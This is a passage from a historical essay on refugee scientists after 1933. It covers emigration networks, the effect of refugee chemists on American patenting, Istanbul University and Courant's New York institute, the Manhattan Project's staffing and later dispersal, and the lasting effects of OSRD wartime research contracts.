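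Ties also seem to have steered people towards particular countries. Having ten more early emigrants in Britain or the United States among a person's ties was associated with a 43-point higher chance of moving to one of those two countries, and a 30-point lower chance of moving anywhere else. Former colleagues had a 5 percent chance of working in the same subject and city abroad at some point between 1934 and 1945, compared with 0.3 percent for people who had not been colleagues. These results are weaker evidence than the 5-point effect because an early dismissal made people more likely to leave but didn't affect where they went. The dismissal dates therefore can't rule out that colleagues went to the same places because they shared contacts and preferences.

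If the steering was real, the first few people to leave strongly influenced where a community ended up. But the study measures emigration, not the quality of anyone's research afterwards. Ten people could also follow a bridging colleague to the same country and still end up in ten different towns.

### The effect on American chemistry

The patent study by Moser and colleagues is the best evidence on whether scattered refugees could build a field in their new country. Of 535 chemistry professors and lecturers at German and Austrian universities, 93 lost their posts. Only 26 of them became professionally active in the United States, and 26 in Britain.

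The researchers divided 166 classes, the categories in which the American patent office files similar inventions, into two groups. In 60 classes at least one of the refugees held an American patent, and in the other 106 only other German chemists did. They then counted patents by American inventors, leaving out the refugees' own. The yearly average per class rose from 149 before 1933 to 287 afterwards in the refugees' classes, and from 218 to 249 in the others. After adjusting for factors such as the age of each class and foreign patenting, they attributed about 75 extra patents per class per year to the refugees' arrival, which is the 31 percent increase. The increase came from inventors who were new to the refugees' classes. About 58 more of them entered each class per year than otherwise would have, and three quarters of these had not patented in any of the 166 classes before.

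Employers' hiring choices could have biased the 31 percent figure in either direction. It would be too high if they hired refugees mainly in fields that were about to boom, and the refugees' patent classes were about four years younger than the others. It would be too low if anti-Semitic hiring kept refugees out of promising fields. American universities, for instance, largely closed organic chemistry to refugees, while biochemistry and physical chemistry were open.

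The correction that raised the estimate to 71 percent uses the dismissed chemists' earlier specialities as an instrument, a variable that affects where the refugees worked but has no other connection with American patenting. The calculation has two parts. A class in which a dismissed chemist had patented before 1933 was about 34 percentage points more likely to be one of the refugees' classes. American inventors in such classes also took out about 58 more patents a year after 1933 than those in the remaining classes. If the whole increase came about through the refugees, then:

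effect of refugees on a class = 57.8 ÷ 0.339 ≈ 170 extra patents a year

Compared with an average of 241 patents a year in the classes without refugees, 170 is an increase of 71 percent.

Dividing by 0.339 roughly triples the estimate, including any error in it. If the dismissed chemists worked in fields that would have grown anyway, about three times that growth would be wrongly attributed to the refugees. Moser and colleagues found no sign of this in the age of the classes or in foreign patenting before 1933. However, when they allowed each class to continue its own earlier trend, the estimates became smaller or much less precise, and they acknowledge that the original figures may be too high. It is fairly safe to conclude that American invention grew faster in the refugees' fields, but neither 31 nor 71 percent is a reliable measure of how much faster.

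The 26 professors don't deserve all the credit either. Only 13 of them held American patents. At least 34 younger German chemists, including students and research assistants, also moved to the United States and tended to work in the same fields.

Still, the patents show that local inventors carried on the work. The researchers found 47 inventors who had patented jointly with a refugee. They held eight patents from before 1933 and 568 from afterwards. Most of these patents did not name a refugee. Many of the inventors were probably at the start of their careers and would have patented something anyway. But 83 percent of their later patents were exclusively in the refugees' patent classes, compared with half of the eight earlier ones.

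### The four dates for individual placement

A few scholars found work abroad within months of Germany's civil service law of 7 April 1933, as Courant did at Cambridge, but placing the rest took much longer. Of 1,639 scholars who had lost their posts in Germany, about half (835) had found positions abroad by the end of 1936, and only about a quarter (432) had positions that appeared to be permanent.

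Placed scholars joined seminars that their host departments already ran, so the first notable results came quickly. The physicist Hans Bethe moved to Manchester in 1933 and developed a theory of the deuteron, the nucleus of heavy hydrogen, in 1934. That was too soon after his arrival to credit much of the work to Manchester.

It is hardest to tell when the first locally trained researchers emerged, because the refugees' students graduated alongside everyone else's and took jobs in the same departments. The nearest substitute is patent data from chemistry. From 1940, about seven years after the law, the refugees' co-inventors produced more than twenty patents a year in the patent classes where the refugees worked, up from fewer than ten. The gap in patenting between those classes and the rest was widest in the 1950s and early 1960s, when many of the refugee professors had already reached retirement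 age.

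## Institutions built around refugees: Istanbul and New York

In the summer of 1933 the Turkish government wanted Richard Courant to direct a new mathematics institute in Istanbul. Courant visited the city, wrote a plan based on his old institute in Göttingen, and declined the job. A year later he joined New York University and built an institute there. Scholars placed one by one had usually joined departments that already worked well, but the refugees in Istanbul and New York had to create research centres where there had been little research before.

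The two institutes are more comparable than most because Courant planned one and ran the other. The fairest comparison is between their mathematicians, since the Turkish government staffed a whole university at once, from law to medicine, while New York University had one small department that grew slowly.

### The Istanbul reform

In 1933 Turkey had one university, the Darülfünun, or "house of science". The republic was ten years old, and its president, Kemal Atatürk, had already replaced the legal code and the alphabet. His government asked Albert Malche, a professor of education in Geneva, to assess the university. *German mathematicians in exile in Turkey* (Eden and Irzik, 2012) explains that Malche found an outdated teaching institution that produced no original research and had lost touch with society. The education minister, Reşit Galip, also publicly accused the professors of lacking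 enthusiasm for Atatürk's reforms.

The government closed the Darülfünun on 31 July 1933 and opened Istanbul University the next day. The reform took in displaced scientists, but it also dismissed 157 of the 240 members of the old teaching staff, including 71 full professors. That is 65 percent, more than four times the share that German universities lost in the first two years of the Nazi dismissals.

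Most of the dismissed Turkish scholars were shut out of the new system, although a few later reached important positions. Only two of the five main mathematicians kept their jobs. If Malche was right, Turkey lost little research when the others went. But the government wanted some of them gone for political reasons, and a purge that large probably removed some scholars worth keeping.

In May 1933, Malche wrote to Philipp Schwartz, a pathologist who had fled Frankfurt and led the refugees' own placement office in Zurich. Schwartz travelled to Ankara in July to meet Galip, hoping to secure three posts. According to Physics Today's *The unlikely haven for 1930s German scientists* (2018), he left seven hours later with 30.

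By the end of the year 42 German academics had started work at the university. Between 1933 and 1945 it employed 52 émigré full professors, with 16 in medicine, 15 in sciences, 14 in letters and 7 in law. About 80 assistants, technicians and nurses came as well. Other refugees went to Ankara or advised ministries. Refugee History's *Jewish Academic Solidarity in Turkish Exile* puts the total for all of Turkey at about 800 German-speaking experts, and the government's spending on the programme up to 1938 at 2.4 million Turkish pounds.

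### Contracts and working conditions

The offers went out quickly. On 21 September 1933 Malche wrote to the economist Fritz Neumark in Frankfurt to offer him a chair of "Social Hygiene and Statistics". The We Refugees Archive's *Appointment as professor of Fritz Neumark to the academic chair in Istanbul* reproduces the letter, in which Malche asked for a prompt answer and promised that a contract would follow.

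Eden and Irzik describe the typical terms for a professor:

- The contract lasted five years.
- The salary was a fixed net sum, and at least some contracts protected it from tax increases.
- The government paid the family's moving expenses in both directions.
- The professor could lecture in German, French or English for three years, and then had to lecture in Turkish.

The paid journey home suggests that neither side assumed the stay would be permanent. The government also kept control of appointments. Erichsen reports in *In the shadow of important men* that Istanbul University was the country's only university until 1944, that it belonged to the education ministry and had no autonomy until 1946, and that the Council of Ministers decided on every foreign appointment.

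In 1936 a foreign full professor earned on average about two and a half times as much as a Turkish one, and some foreign professors earned more than the university's president. Many Turkish lecturers, who taught at two institutions to earn enough to live on, complained about the pay gap. Junior refugees had a much harder time than the professors. Fritz Rudolf Kraus, an expert on ancient Mesopotamia, came to the Istanbul museums in 1937 on a ten-month contract. He later had to borrow from a fund that Schwartz ran and the German professors paid into each month.

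At first, interpreters translated the professors' lectures a passage at a time. Several refugees soon wrote textbooks in Turkish. The applied mathematician William Prager published one on mechanics in 1935, and the astronomers Erwin Finlay Freundlich and Wolfgang Gleissberg wrote one on astronomy. Prager's task was especially awkward because the government was replacing foreign words in Turkish with newly invented ones, so technical terms could change within a couple of years.

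Experimental scientists struggled to find equipment. In autumn 1933, Schwartz reported that the medical faculty was short of equipment and buildings, and Citizendium's *Atatürk’s university reforms* mentions a stock of only 30 very old microscopes. The physicist Arthur von Hippel lost 18 boxes of apparatus to Turkish customs and tried to build instruments from things he found in bazaars. He left for Copenhagen in 1934.

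### The mathematicians in Istanbul

Courant proposed at least three full chairs, close links with the applied sciences, a proper library and a famous visitor for a month or two each year. He wanted professors between 30 and 45, young enough to adapt. He praised Kerim Erim, one of the two mathematicians who had kept their jobs, as the "nucleus" of the new institute.

He gave different people different reasons for not taking the post himself. He told the Rockefeller Foundation that he seriously doubted Istanbul could reach a European standard within a few years, and he told a fellow mathematician that a younger person should do it. Siegmund-Schultze (2009), in *Mathematicians Fleeing from Nazi Germany*, thinks money mattered too. The post went to Richard von Mises, who was 50 and had directed the institute of applied mathematics in Berlin. Prager, who was 30, came with him, and Hilda Geiringer,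 von Mises's assistant in Berlin, followed in 1934.

All three published a great deal in Istanbul. Von Mises produced 30 publications in six years and Prager 18 articles in eight, despite teaching 14 hours a week. Geiringer wrote at least 18 papers and began a new line of research because she had biologists as colleagues there. Members of the medical faculty asked her how the mix of blood types changes when two populations merge. Starting from such questions, she worked out how the distribution of gene combinations in one generation determines the distribution in the next. She continued this research in the United States.

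The teaching is harder to judge. Cahit Arf, perhaps the most distinguished Turkish mathematician of the century, was one of the assistants who translated the lectures. He recalled that he and his friends looked for mistakes in them but "did not learn much" from von Mises and Prager, partly because both sides were too proud. He thought the real benefit was the example of professors who did original research. Arf had also studied in Paris and took his doctorate in Göttingen in 1938, so he needed the newcomers less than most students did.

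Other students learned much more. Eden and Irzik list eleven doctoral theses, completed between 1939 and 1949, that grew out of von Mises's and Prager's work. Six of the students became professors at Turkish universities. The others included two schoolteachers in Istanbul and a future rector of Kabul University.

Von Mises and Geiringer left in 1939, and Prager in 1941. The government had refused to renew Geiringer's contract, on the grounds that Turks could now fill such posts. Von Mises thought this premature, and refused to negotiate his own renewal unless hers was granted. He also feared that Germany might capture him. He had been the best-paid professor in the university in 1934, but he went to Harvard without a salary. Geiringer got stuck in Lisbon when war broke out, and reached America only after von Mises found her a post at Bryn Mawr College.

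Prager had tried to stay, applying for Turkish citizenship with several colleagues early in 1939 at the rector's request, but the government shelved the applications after the war began. He remained a German citizen in a country allied with Britain and France, while German diplomats pressed the Turks to get rid of the refugees. Brown University in Rhode Island offered him better pay and a chance to help found a centre for applied mathematics.

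After they left, Erim took over their doctoral students and supervised new ones. In 1941–42 the institute had eleven teachers and offered 28 courses, and the only foreigner was the British mathematician Patrick du Val. But most of these teachers preferred pure mathematics. A 1946 law then banned academics from teaching at two institutions at once, and Ratip Berker, a specialist in fluid flow, gave up his post at Istanbul University to stay at the new Istanbul Technical University. Four of the eleven doctoral students became professors there, compared with two at Istanbul University. By the 1950s the applied mathematics that the refugees had brought to Istanbul University was flourishing mainly at the Technical University.

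### How historians judge the Istanbul experiment

Some refugee professors liked to say that Istanbul had become the best German university. Eden and Irzik are similarly generous, arguing that the refugees, most of whom headed their own institutes, shaped Turkish scholarship for years, and that applied mathematics in Turkey owed much to von Mises, Prager and Geiringer. In 1952 Istanbul hosted the international congress on mechanics, with more than 600 participants. Only the United States sent more people than Turkey.

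Other accounts stress the friction. Language on the Move's *Internationalization of higher education, 1933* describes how Turkish colleagues resented the newcomers and could complain openly about their failure to teach in Turkish. It also argues that some refugees adapted their research to the state's nationalist and racial ideas. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach wrote to a friend in America that he found the experience intellectually disappointing. He complained of nationalism and anti-Semitism among the students, and thought the reform had little support outside the government.

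Both views can be right, because Turkey gained a field it had not had before, while the refugees gained safe jobs for a few years but no lasting home for their research community. It is less clear how long most of them stayed. According to Refugee History, the majority of the 800 experts soon moved on to Britain or America, while TurkOfAmerica's *German Scientists' Exile in Turkey* places the main departure after 1945. Perhaps professors on long contracts stayed longer than assistants and short-term advisers.

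Some departments kept their founders for decades. Alfred Heilbronn, a botanist from Münster who introduced modern genetics to Turkey, taught in Istanbul from 1933 to 1960 and supervised eleven doctoral theses. The zoologist Curt Kosswig stayed until 1955 and supervised nine. Schwartz ran the pathology department until 1952. The biologists kept a research school together while working under the same government and facing the same language problem as the mathematicians who left.

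### Courant's department in New York

Courant came to New York University in 1934 as a visiting professor. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Courant Appointed Visiting Professor* reported that the Rockefeller Foundation and the American committee for displaced scholars paid for the post. The university was little known in mathematics, and in 1935 it asked him to build up its graduate department.

Courant had plenty of students because New York was full of bright young people, many from immigrant families. He called the city "a reservoir of talent". Teachers were harder to find. Kurt Friedrichs, a former student and collaborator from Göttingen, and the American James Stoker joined him in 1937. With a few existing members of the department, they formed what the Courant Institute's *History of Courant* describes as a closely knit research group.

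Courant's department in New York was still poor in 1939. Wolfgang Wasow, another refugee mathematician, remembered that it had one small room, one secretary and a library that consisted mostly of Courant's own collection of papers. Courant sounded discouraged about his position. Istanbul would have looked like the more successful project that year. It had a faculty journal, several professors of mathematics and its first two doctorates in the subject, and the state paid for everything.

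The war changed this, because American universities had trained many good pure mathematicians but hardly any applied ones, and the armed forces suddenly needed people who could calculate how shock waves travel or how structures fail. Courant had become an American citizen just in time to take part in war research. He joined the Applied Mathematics Panel, a government body that organised such work, and his department took on contracts from it. Shields's *The god Mars helped his fledging endeavor* takes its title from Courant's later remark about what the war had done for him.

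Contract work can easily crowd out everything else, and many wartime teams dissolved when their project ended. Courant's group kept doing basic research and teaching advanced students throughout the war, so it still had its own students and ideas in 1945, when the urgent problems went away.

The group's funding continued after the war, with support from the Office of Naval Research, which funded a great deal of American science in that period, and other government agencies. In 1946 the group became the Institute for Mathematics and Mechanics, and Fritz John joined the staff. In 1952 the Atomic Energy Commission installed a UNIVAC, the first computer on sale in the United States, at the university. Courant retired from teaching in 1958, and Stoker succeeded him as director.

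The university renamed the institute after Courant three years later, according to NYU Libraries. Private foundations next paid much of the bill for a large item when the institute got its new building, which opened in 1965. The Sloan and Ford foundations contributed, as did the government's National Science Foundation. The building came about thirty years after Courant started at the university on a salary paid with outside money.

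The institute trained one of its own later directors, Peter Lax, a Hungarian refugee who was 15 when his family reached New York in 1941. According to the Simons Foundation's *Peter Lax* (2014), the mathematician Gábor Szegő, a relative by marriage, told the family that Courant was exceptionally good with young people. Lax enrolled at New York University in 1943, spent part of his military service at Los Alamos and took his doctorate under Friedrichs in 1949. He became an assistant professor at the university in 1951 and directed the institute from 1972 to 1980.

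### The Institute for Advanced Study

Courant might have gone to Princeton instead. The Institute for Advanced Study had opened there shortly before the dismissals in Germany and gave permanent, well-paid posts to Albert Einstein and the mathematicians Hermann Weyl and John von Neumann. Its professors had no degree students and few teaching duties. It also gave temporary stipends to visiting scholars, including some refugees.

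Abraham Flexner, director of the Institute for Advanced Study, told Courant in September 1933 that Courant's field lay outside the institute's plans. Oswald Veblen, the leading mathematician there, had privately given another reason, his fear that Courant's "organizing power" would harm the institute. Veblen thought many American universities needed just that power.

He was probably right about both. Few refuges could have been better for an established scientist, who could resume research on arrival. But the institute depended on universities to train its future members. It also favoured pure mathematics and refused stipends to several applied mathematicians, including Emil Gumbel and Felix Bernstein.

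### Why the founders stayed in New York

Local students and a steady funder were both necessary, but they don't by themselves explain why New York and Istanbul had different outcomes, because Istanbul had them first. The Turkish state paid for five-year posts from the beginning, while Courant started on temporary grants and had no large funder until the war. Istanbul also had able students, some of whom completed doctorates in applied mathematics within six years of the professors' arrival.

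Language slowed the work. Prager needed about two years before he could lecture in Turkish, and von Mises and Geiringer needed four. In 1937 Prager complained to Courant that preparing lectures in Turkish took too much of his time. In New York Courant could teach in English, which he had already used at Cambridge. But the biologists in Istanbul also had to learn Turkish, and they still trained twenty doctoral students. The language barrier may explain a delay of a few years, but not why one group left and another stayed.

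Isolation seems to have hurt the mathematicians' morale more than their output. Unlike many scientists isolated by the First World War, von Mises, Prager and Geiringer kept publishing at a good rate. They could still write to colleagues abroad, and Prager presented results at a congress in Massachusetts in 1938. But Prager missed having a good library and stimulating colleagues, which made an offer from Brown more attractive.

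American wealth was decisive for the size of Courant's institute. Turkey couldn't have matched the navy's research budget or bought a UNIVAC. American wealth explains less about the departures from Istanbul, since von Mises gave up the university's highest salary for no salary. The money also reached Courant mainly after 1941, when all three mathematicians had already left Turkey.

Demand from other employers and the refugees' lack of security best explain the timing. A professor in Istanbul depended on ministers to renew his contract and had little prospect of citizenship. By 1939 he also had good reason to fear a German victory. American universities were beginning to seek applied mathematicians. Courant and Friedrichs were already in the United States, where the others hoped to move. They could become citizens, and Princeton, the most desirable alternative for Courant, had already turned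 him down.

The biologists are a useful but imperfect check on this explanation. They may have received fewer tempting offers than the mathematicians, or simply liked living in Turkey. Botanists and zoologists could also study plants and animals there that were unavailable in Münster, a reason to prefer Istanbul that mathematicians did not have. Without a record of the offers each person received, we cannot separate these reasons.

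Istanbul also shows that a school can survive losing its founders if a capable local colleague is there from the start. Erim knew von Mises's work before they met, could deal with the ministry, and had the standing to supervise doctorates after 1941. Five of the eleven students completed their theses under him after the refugees had gone. In New York, Courant stayed for decades, so the school did not have to manage without its founder so early.

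### The four dates for Istanbul and New York

Istanbul started faster because a government can create thirty posts in an afternoon. New York still became one of the world's leading centres of applied mathematics, despite its slower start.

| | Istanbul | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Break or arrival | German law of April 1933; arrivals from autumn 1933 | German law of April 1933; Courant arrived in 1934 |
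| First paid posts and workplace | Autumn 1933 | 1934, on outside grants; still one small room in 1939 |
| First regular seminar or notable result | Faculty journal and annual public lectures, 1935 | Research group, 1937; Courant's paper on finite elements, 1943 |
| First locally trained researcher in a post | 1945 at the latest | 1951 at the latest |

The finite element method divides a complicated shape, such as an aircraft wing, into small, simple pieces and solves the equations approximately across them. Engineers now use it widely, but Siegmund-Schultze notes that Courant's paper remained obscure for years, so it brought the department little fame at the time. The Istanbul journal is a better sign of activity than of quality, because von Mises, Prager and Geiringer wrote half of its mathematical articles up to 1939.

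The last row refers to Ferruh Şemin in Istanbul and Lax in New York. Şemin took his doctorate in Istanbul in 1944 and became a professor there a year later. Neither man was necessarily the first to find a post. Lax was only 17 when he enrolled, nine years after Courant's arrival, and older students had probably found posts before him. The six-year gap between the two dates is therefore poor evidence that Istanbul trained successors faster.

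## The Manhattan Project: concentration, then dispersal

Peter Lax, the refugee who later directed Courant's institute, spent part of his military service at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. Many of the physicists there had also fled Europe. They had found university posts one at a time in the 1930s. From 1943, the American government gathered them and thousands of other people on a remote mesa to work on the bomb. Within six months of Japan's surrender, every leader of the laboratory's technical divisions had left.

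The Manhattan Project, the US Army's bomb programme, included a mission laboratory at Los Alamos and huge factories for uranium and plutonium. Goldberg (1995), in *Groves and the Scientists*, stresses that General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, saw the scientists' work as only one of many critical components.

### The émigrés' route

Physics Today traced the first moves of 126 displaced physicists, of whom 36 went to Britain and 30 to the United States. Other émigrés came earlier or later. According to the Nuclear Museum's *Scientific Exodus* (2014), Princeton hired John von Neumann and Eugene Wigner in 1930, Hans Bethe and Edward Teller reached America in 1935, and Mussolini's anti-Semitic laws of 1938 drove out Enrico Fermi and Emilio Segrè. Most of them therefore had at least four years to settle before Los Alamos opened.

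In Britain, two refugees at the University of Birmingham, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, revived a project that had nearly stalled. A splitting uranium nucleus releases two or three neutrons, which can split other nuclei and sustain a chain reaction. The reaction dies out in uranium-238, which makes up most natural uranium. The other 0.7 percent is mostly uranium-235, which neutrons of any speed can split. In a small lump of uranium-235, too many neutrons escape for the reaction to continue, but above the critical mass it grows. In a memorandum of March 1940, Frisch and Peierls predicted that this mass was reasonably small and outlined how a weapon might bring it together.

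Fakley's *The British Mission* calls the memorandum the turning point, because the government had by then moved resources from uranium to more promising defence work. By the summer of 1941, a British committee had concluded that a bomb was feasible. An American committee that had copies of its reports reached similar conclusions in November.

Restrictions on enemy aliens both helped and hindered this work. Most Birmingham physicists were working on radar, which was too secret for German and Austrian refugees, so Frisch and Peierls had time for a problem that officials did not take very seriously. The committee that took up their idea at first excluded both of them because of their origins. In America, Fermi became an enemy alien in December 1941, when Italy and the United States went to war. For most of the following year, he needed permission to travel between New York and Chicago, where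 he was building the first nuclear reactor.

Britain and America stopped sharing most of their results in 1942, when the US Army took over the American work. Roosevelt and Churchill restored cooperation in the Quebec Agreement of 19 August 1943. By then, Fakley reports, the estimated cost of the American project had passed a billion dollars, while Britain was spending about half a million pounds that year. James Chadwick, the senior British scientist, decided his colleagues would be most useful in America. About 35 went to Berkeley and 19 to Los Alamos.

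Groves later made two remarks about the British that seem to conflict. By Fakley's account, he praised their early work and their scientists but thought the United States could have managed without them. *Looks can be deceiving* (Gibson, 2022) quotes him as saying that without British interest there would probably have been no bomb to drop on Hiroshima. He may have meant that the early push from Britain mattered more than the people who came later. If so, two refugees with ordinary university posts did more to speed up the project in March 1940 than most of the British Mission did after 1943.

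### How many of the leaders were refugees

The Nuclear Museum's list of refugees involved in the Manhattan Project includes Albert Einstein, who by the museum's account did not contribute directly to the bomb, and Fermi's son Giulio, who was seven when Los Alamos opened. A list of refugees can't show what share of the project's leaders were refugees.

Fakley names all 19 members of the British Mission at Los Alamos, five of whom were refugees: Frisch, Peierls, Klaus Fuchs, George Placzek and Joseph Rotblat. Of the six members who headed joint British and American groups, three were refugees. At the end of the war, the laboratory's seven technical divisions had eight leaders, two of whom, Bethe and Fermi, had left Europe in the 1930s because of persecution.

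Some sources give higher figures, but they measure different things. Gibson reports that more than half of the 17 Nobel laureates who worked or consulted at Los Alamos were foreign-born, which would include British visitors and people who came to America as small children. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *A note on the door* describes a May 1945 roster of the Theoretical Division on which six of the eight leaders had Jewish names. Some of them, such as Richard Feynman, were born in the United States.

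Refugees therefore seem to have held a substantial minority of the senior posts and to have been best represented in theoretical work. These groups are small, so counting a different set of posts would change the percentages a lot.

### One site and one deadline

In 1942, nine American institutions were measuring the nuclear properties that a bomb designer would need. They worked under separate contracts in places as far apart as Stanford, Houston and Cornell. The official history, *Manhattan District History Project Y The Los Alamos Project* (Hawkins, Truslow and Smith, 1961), states that this scattering seriously hampered even the initial work and would have made the engineering impossible. Many of the same people then continued the work together at Los Alamos. The project's money and priority increased at the same time, so the move is not a clean test of how proximity affects research.

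J. Robert Oppenheimer, the scientific director, staffed the laboratory largely by moving whole groups from universities, along with their equipment. A Princeton group went to Harvard, learned to run the cyclotron there, a type of particle accelerator, and took it apart for shipping to New Mexico. The Wisconsin group brought two electrostatic generators, and another group brought an accelerator from Illinois. According to Hawkins and colleagues, work began much earlier than it otherwise could have. These physicists avoided the losses that set back many of the scientists whose laboratories burned down, but the universities had to do without the people and the machines.

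The factories needed about two years to produce enough uranium-235 and plutonium, and the scientists had to have a working design by then. They therefore put great effort into learning some facts early. Chemists in Chicago measured the density of plutonium from a few millionths of a gram, although the measurement would have been easy once the factories delivered more.

The laboratory also had enough money to pursue two designs at once. The favoured design was a gun that fired one piece of nuclear material into another. The alternative, implosion, used explosives to squeeze a sphere of material from all sides. At first, almost no one except the physicist Seth Neddermeyer thought implosion was the better method. In 1944 the scientists discovered that the gun would not work with plutonium, and implosion became the main programme. With an ordinary research budget, the director might have dropped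 implosion long before then.

Los Alamos Scientific Laboratory's *Manhattan District History Nonscientific Aspects of Los Alamos Project Y* (1973) puts the total cost of the site at about $57.9 million. That is more than a hundred times what the Rockefeller Foundation spent on 151 refugee scholars between 1933 and 1936, without adjusting for inflation.

### Living on the mesa

The planners provided housing and utilities for at most 300 people. The population was about 1,500 in January 1943, mostly construction workers. It grew to 5,675 by the end of 1944 and roughly 10,000 by the end of 1946. Because the contractors never knew how much they would have to build, they kept adding to the site in small, expensive steps.

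The first months were slow. Oppenheimer and a few colleagues arrived on 15 March 1943 to find the laboratory unfinished. Families crowded into ranches around Santa Fe, and cars, sometimes carrying everyone's lunch, broke down on the mountain road. Hawkins and colleagues write that the working day was short and irregular and that night work was impossible.

Once the houses were ready, scientists could live with their families a short walk from work. Thorpe and Shapin (2000), in *Who Was J. Robert Oppenheimer?*, report that the average age of the scientific staff was 29 or 24, depending on the calculation. One resident recalled that the town had no invalids, in-laws, unemployed, poor, or idle rich. Many remembered the war years as the best of their lives.

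The army reserved most family housing for scientists, and skilled mechanics often left because they had nowhere to live. Enlisted men could not bring their families at all, even when they worked beside civilians who had brought theirs. For a time, a fence with a guarded gate kept soldiers and construction workers out of the civilian area in the evenings unless they had an invitation. According to the laboratory's own history, the project never recovered from the resentment this treatment caused.

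### Secrecy and the colloquium

Groves originally planned to make the scientists army officers, but many of the physicists Oppenheimer wanted to hire objected to joining the army. The normal military practice was also compartmentalisation, telling each person only what their own task required. Many of the physicists knew from other war research how much time people waste when they can't ask a colleague a question.

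Groves and Oppenheimer agreed that scientists could talk fairly freely inside the laboratory if the army cut the whole community off from the outside world. This was one reason for choosing such a remote site.

The open discussion helped almost immediately. In April 1943 the theorist Robert Serber lectured on everything then known about the bomb, and the staff spent the second half of the month planning their research in conferences. At one meeting, Neddermeyer presented the first serious theoretical analysis of implosion, and work on it began almost at once. Under strict compartmentalisation, people who could judge the idea might not have heard it.

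Los Alamos soon had a weekly colloquium. According to the Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security*, Groves complained that it revealed too much about the whole project, while Oppenheimer argued that it was good for morale. They agreed to admit scientists but not technicians. Groves still forbade discussion of production schedules and of engineering at the other sites, although Los Alamos needed that information.

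In exchange for this freedom, residents gave up much of their contact with everyone else. The army censored their letters from December 1943 and listened to some long-distance calls. Until the autumn of 1944, residents could leave the immediate area only in emergencies, although scientists could visit other laboratories with permission. The isolation probably harmed their research less than the boycott after the First World War harmed the research of scientists who lost access to foreign work. Much of the world's expertise in the subject was already on the mesa, and the isolation lasted only a couple of years.

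Two scientists at Los Alamos separately passed secrets to the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs gave detailed information about the weapon's design, and Theodore Hall, the laboratory's youngest scientist, gave information about implosion. Open discussion at the laboratory may have helped them, but Fuchs worked on implosion himself and would have known a great deal about it even if discussion had been restricted.

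Many of the scientists gave Oppenheimer much of the credit for making the arrangement work. Thorpe and Shapin point out that this praise came mostly from physicists and that he matters less in other participants' accounts. Even so, he had to defend the colloquium to a general and keep many strong-willed people working together. Another government could copy the fences, housing and budget and still not find a director who could do the same.

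### The dispersal of 1945 and 1946

Technical work practically stopped when the war ended. According to the second volume of the official history (Truslow and Smith, 1961), the eight division leaders left between 1 November 1945 and 8 February 1946. Norris Bradbury, who replaced Oppenheimer in October, expected the staff to shrink to about a third of its wartime size.

People left for many reasons. Professors had jobs waiting, and universities that had lost staff during the war were making generous offers. Some scientists did not want to build weapons in peacetime, and one senior figure proposed abandoning the laboratory and leaving it as a monument. That winter the water supply failed, and trucks brought in about 300,000 gallons a day. In May 1946 Bradbury's administration announced that from 1 September it would stop paying for most people's journeys home, which forced those who were undecided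 to choose whether to stay.

Several groups of colleagues stayed together. Bethe went back to Cornell, where Feynman joined him, and Robert Wilson, who had led the Princeton group and then a division at Los Alamos, followed in 1947. Fermi and Teller went to the University of Chicago, which was founding an institute for nuclear research. Their new colleagues already knew from daily experience how well they worked, so these scientists needed far less of the vouching that Courant had done for refugees in the 1930s. Meanwhile, the government was planning regional laboratories at Brookhaven and Argonne that would work closely with universities.

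Members of the British Mission took home what they had learned. An American law prevented further cooperation on weapon design, but Britain developed both fission and thermonuclear weapons on its own. When the two countries compared their work in 1958, Fakley writes, the results were remarkably similar. Peierls returned to the University of Birmingham and, according to the university, built up theoretical physics there almost single-handedly. The physicist Lew Kowarski, who had escaped from France in 1940 and joined the Allied reactor project in Canada, returned to France and led the construction of its first reactor, which started up in December 1948.

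Los Alamos survived the departures. Los Alamos Science (1983) gives a staff of 1,200 in 1946 and 3,000 in 1954. German departments that lost their best scientists in the 1930s were still behind almost half a century later, but Los Alamos had several advantages over them. Bradbury could replace nearly every division leader with someone who had long experience in the laboratory. Many of those who had left came back as consultants, and 57 outsiders attended a conference there in August 1946. The government also continued to fund the laboratory. However, staff numbers are a poor measure of quality, and much of the laboratory's work was secret, so a comparison of scientific output like Waldinger's would be difficult.

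### Whether this was rebuilding

Most of the émigrés at Los Alamos had re-established their research before they arrived. Bethe had been at Cornell for eight years, and Fermi had started the first nuclear reactor, in Chicago, in December 1942. The army drew on a community that universities and refugee committees had spent a decade rebuilding.

For students, the war was mostly an interruption. Truslow and Smith describe graduate students who had left their courses for war work, started families, specialised narrowly and lost touch with academic life. To help them return, the laboratory began a lecture programme in September 1945, jokingly called Los Alamos University. About 678 people attended, but only 134 earned college credit.

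The project did create a network. Hundreds of young scientists worked beside the leading physicists of the time, and the groups at Cornell and Chicago grew partly out of the friendships they formed. This network increased scientific capacity, though nobody designed the laboratory to produce it, and a cheaper institution might have done the same.

Los Alamos is therefore good evidence that a government can make an established community very productive within two or three years, but only with almost unlimited money and a goal that the researchers themselves think urgent. A displaced community in peacetime seldom has either. The British, who had the scientists but not the money, considered an independent wartime programme and concluded that it could not finish in time to affect the war in Europe.

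### The lasting effect of wartime contracts

The government organised most of its other wartime research differently. The Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), a civilian agency that had also managed the early work on the bomb, paid universities and companies to do research in their own laboratories. Gross and Sampat note in *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* that people who want to copy the wartime effort often cite the Manhattan Project, when OSRD would be the better example.

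Gross and Sampat have also measured the lasting effects of OSRD's contracts. The National Bureau of Economic Research summarized an early version of the study in *World War II R&D Spending Catalyzed Post-War Innovation Hubs* (2020). OSRD signed more than 2,200 contracts worth about $7.4 billion in recent prices. The economists used archival records to trace where the money went and which inventions came from it, and linked these to American and foreign patents.

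They then made two comparisons, the first between countries. By 1970, patenting in the technologies that OSRD had supported was more than 50 percent higher in the United States than in Britain and France.

The second comparison was within the United States, between counties and technologies with a lot of OSRD research and those with little. For example, one could compare electronics patents near the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where scientists developed radar, with those in a county that had hardly any contracts. Waldinger had similarly compared German departments with many dismissals to those with few.

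Patenting in the heavily funded places rose during the war, fell back to its earlier level when the contracts ended, and then climbed for decades. Places with twice as many OSRD patents in the 1940s had 60 to 65 percent higher employment in communications and electronics manufacturing in the 1970s. Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, find that the effects lasted until at least the 1970s and attribute them mainly to agglomeration, the tendency of firms and skilled people to settle near others in the same field.

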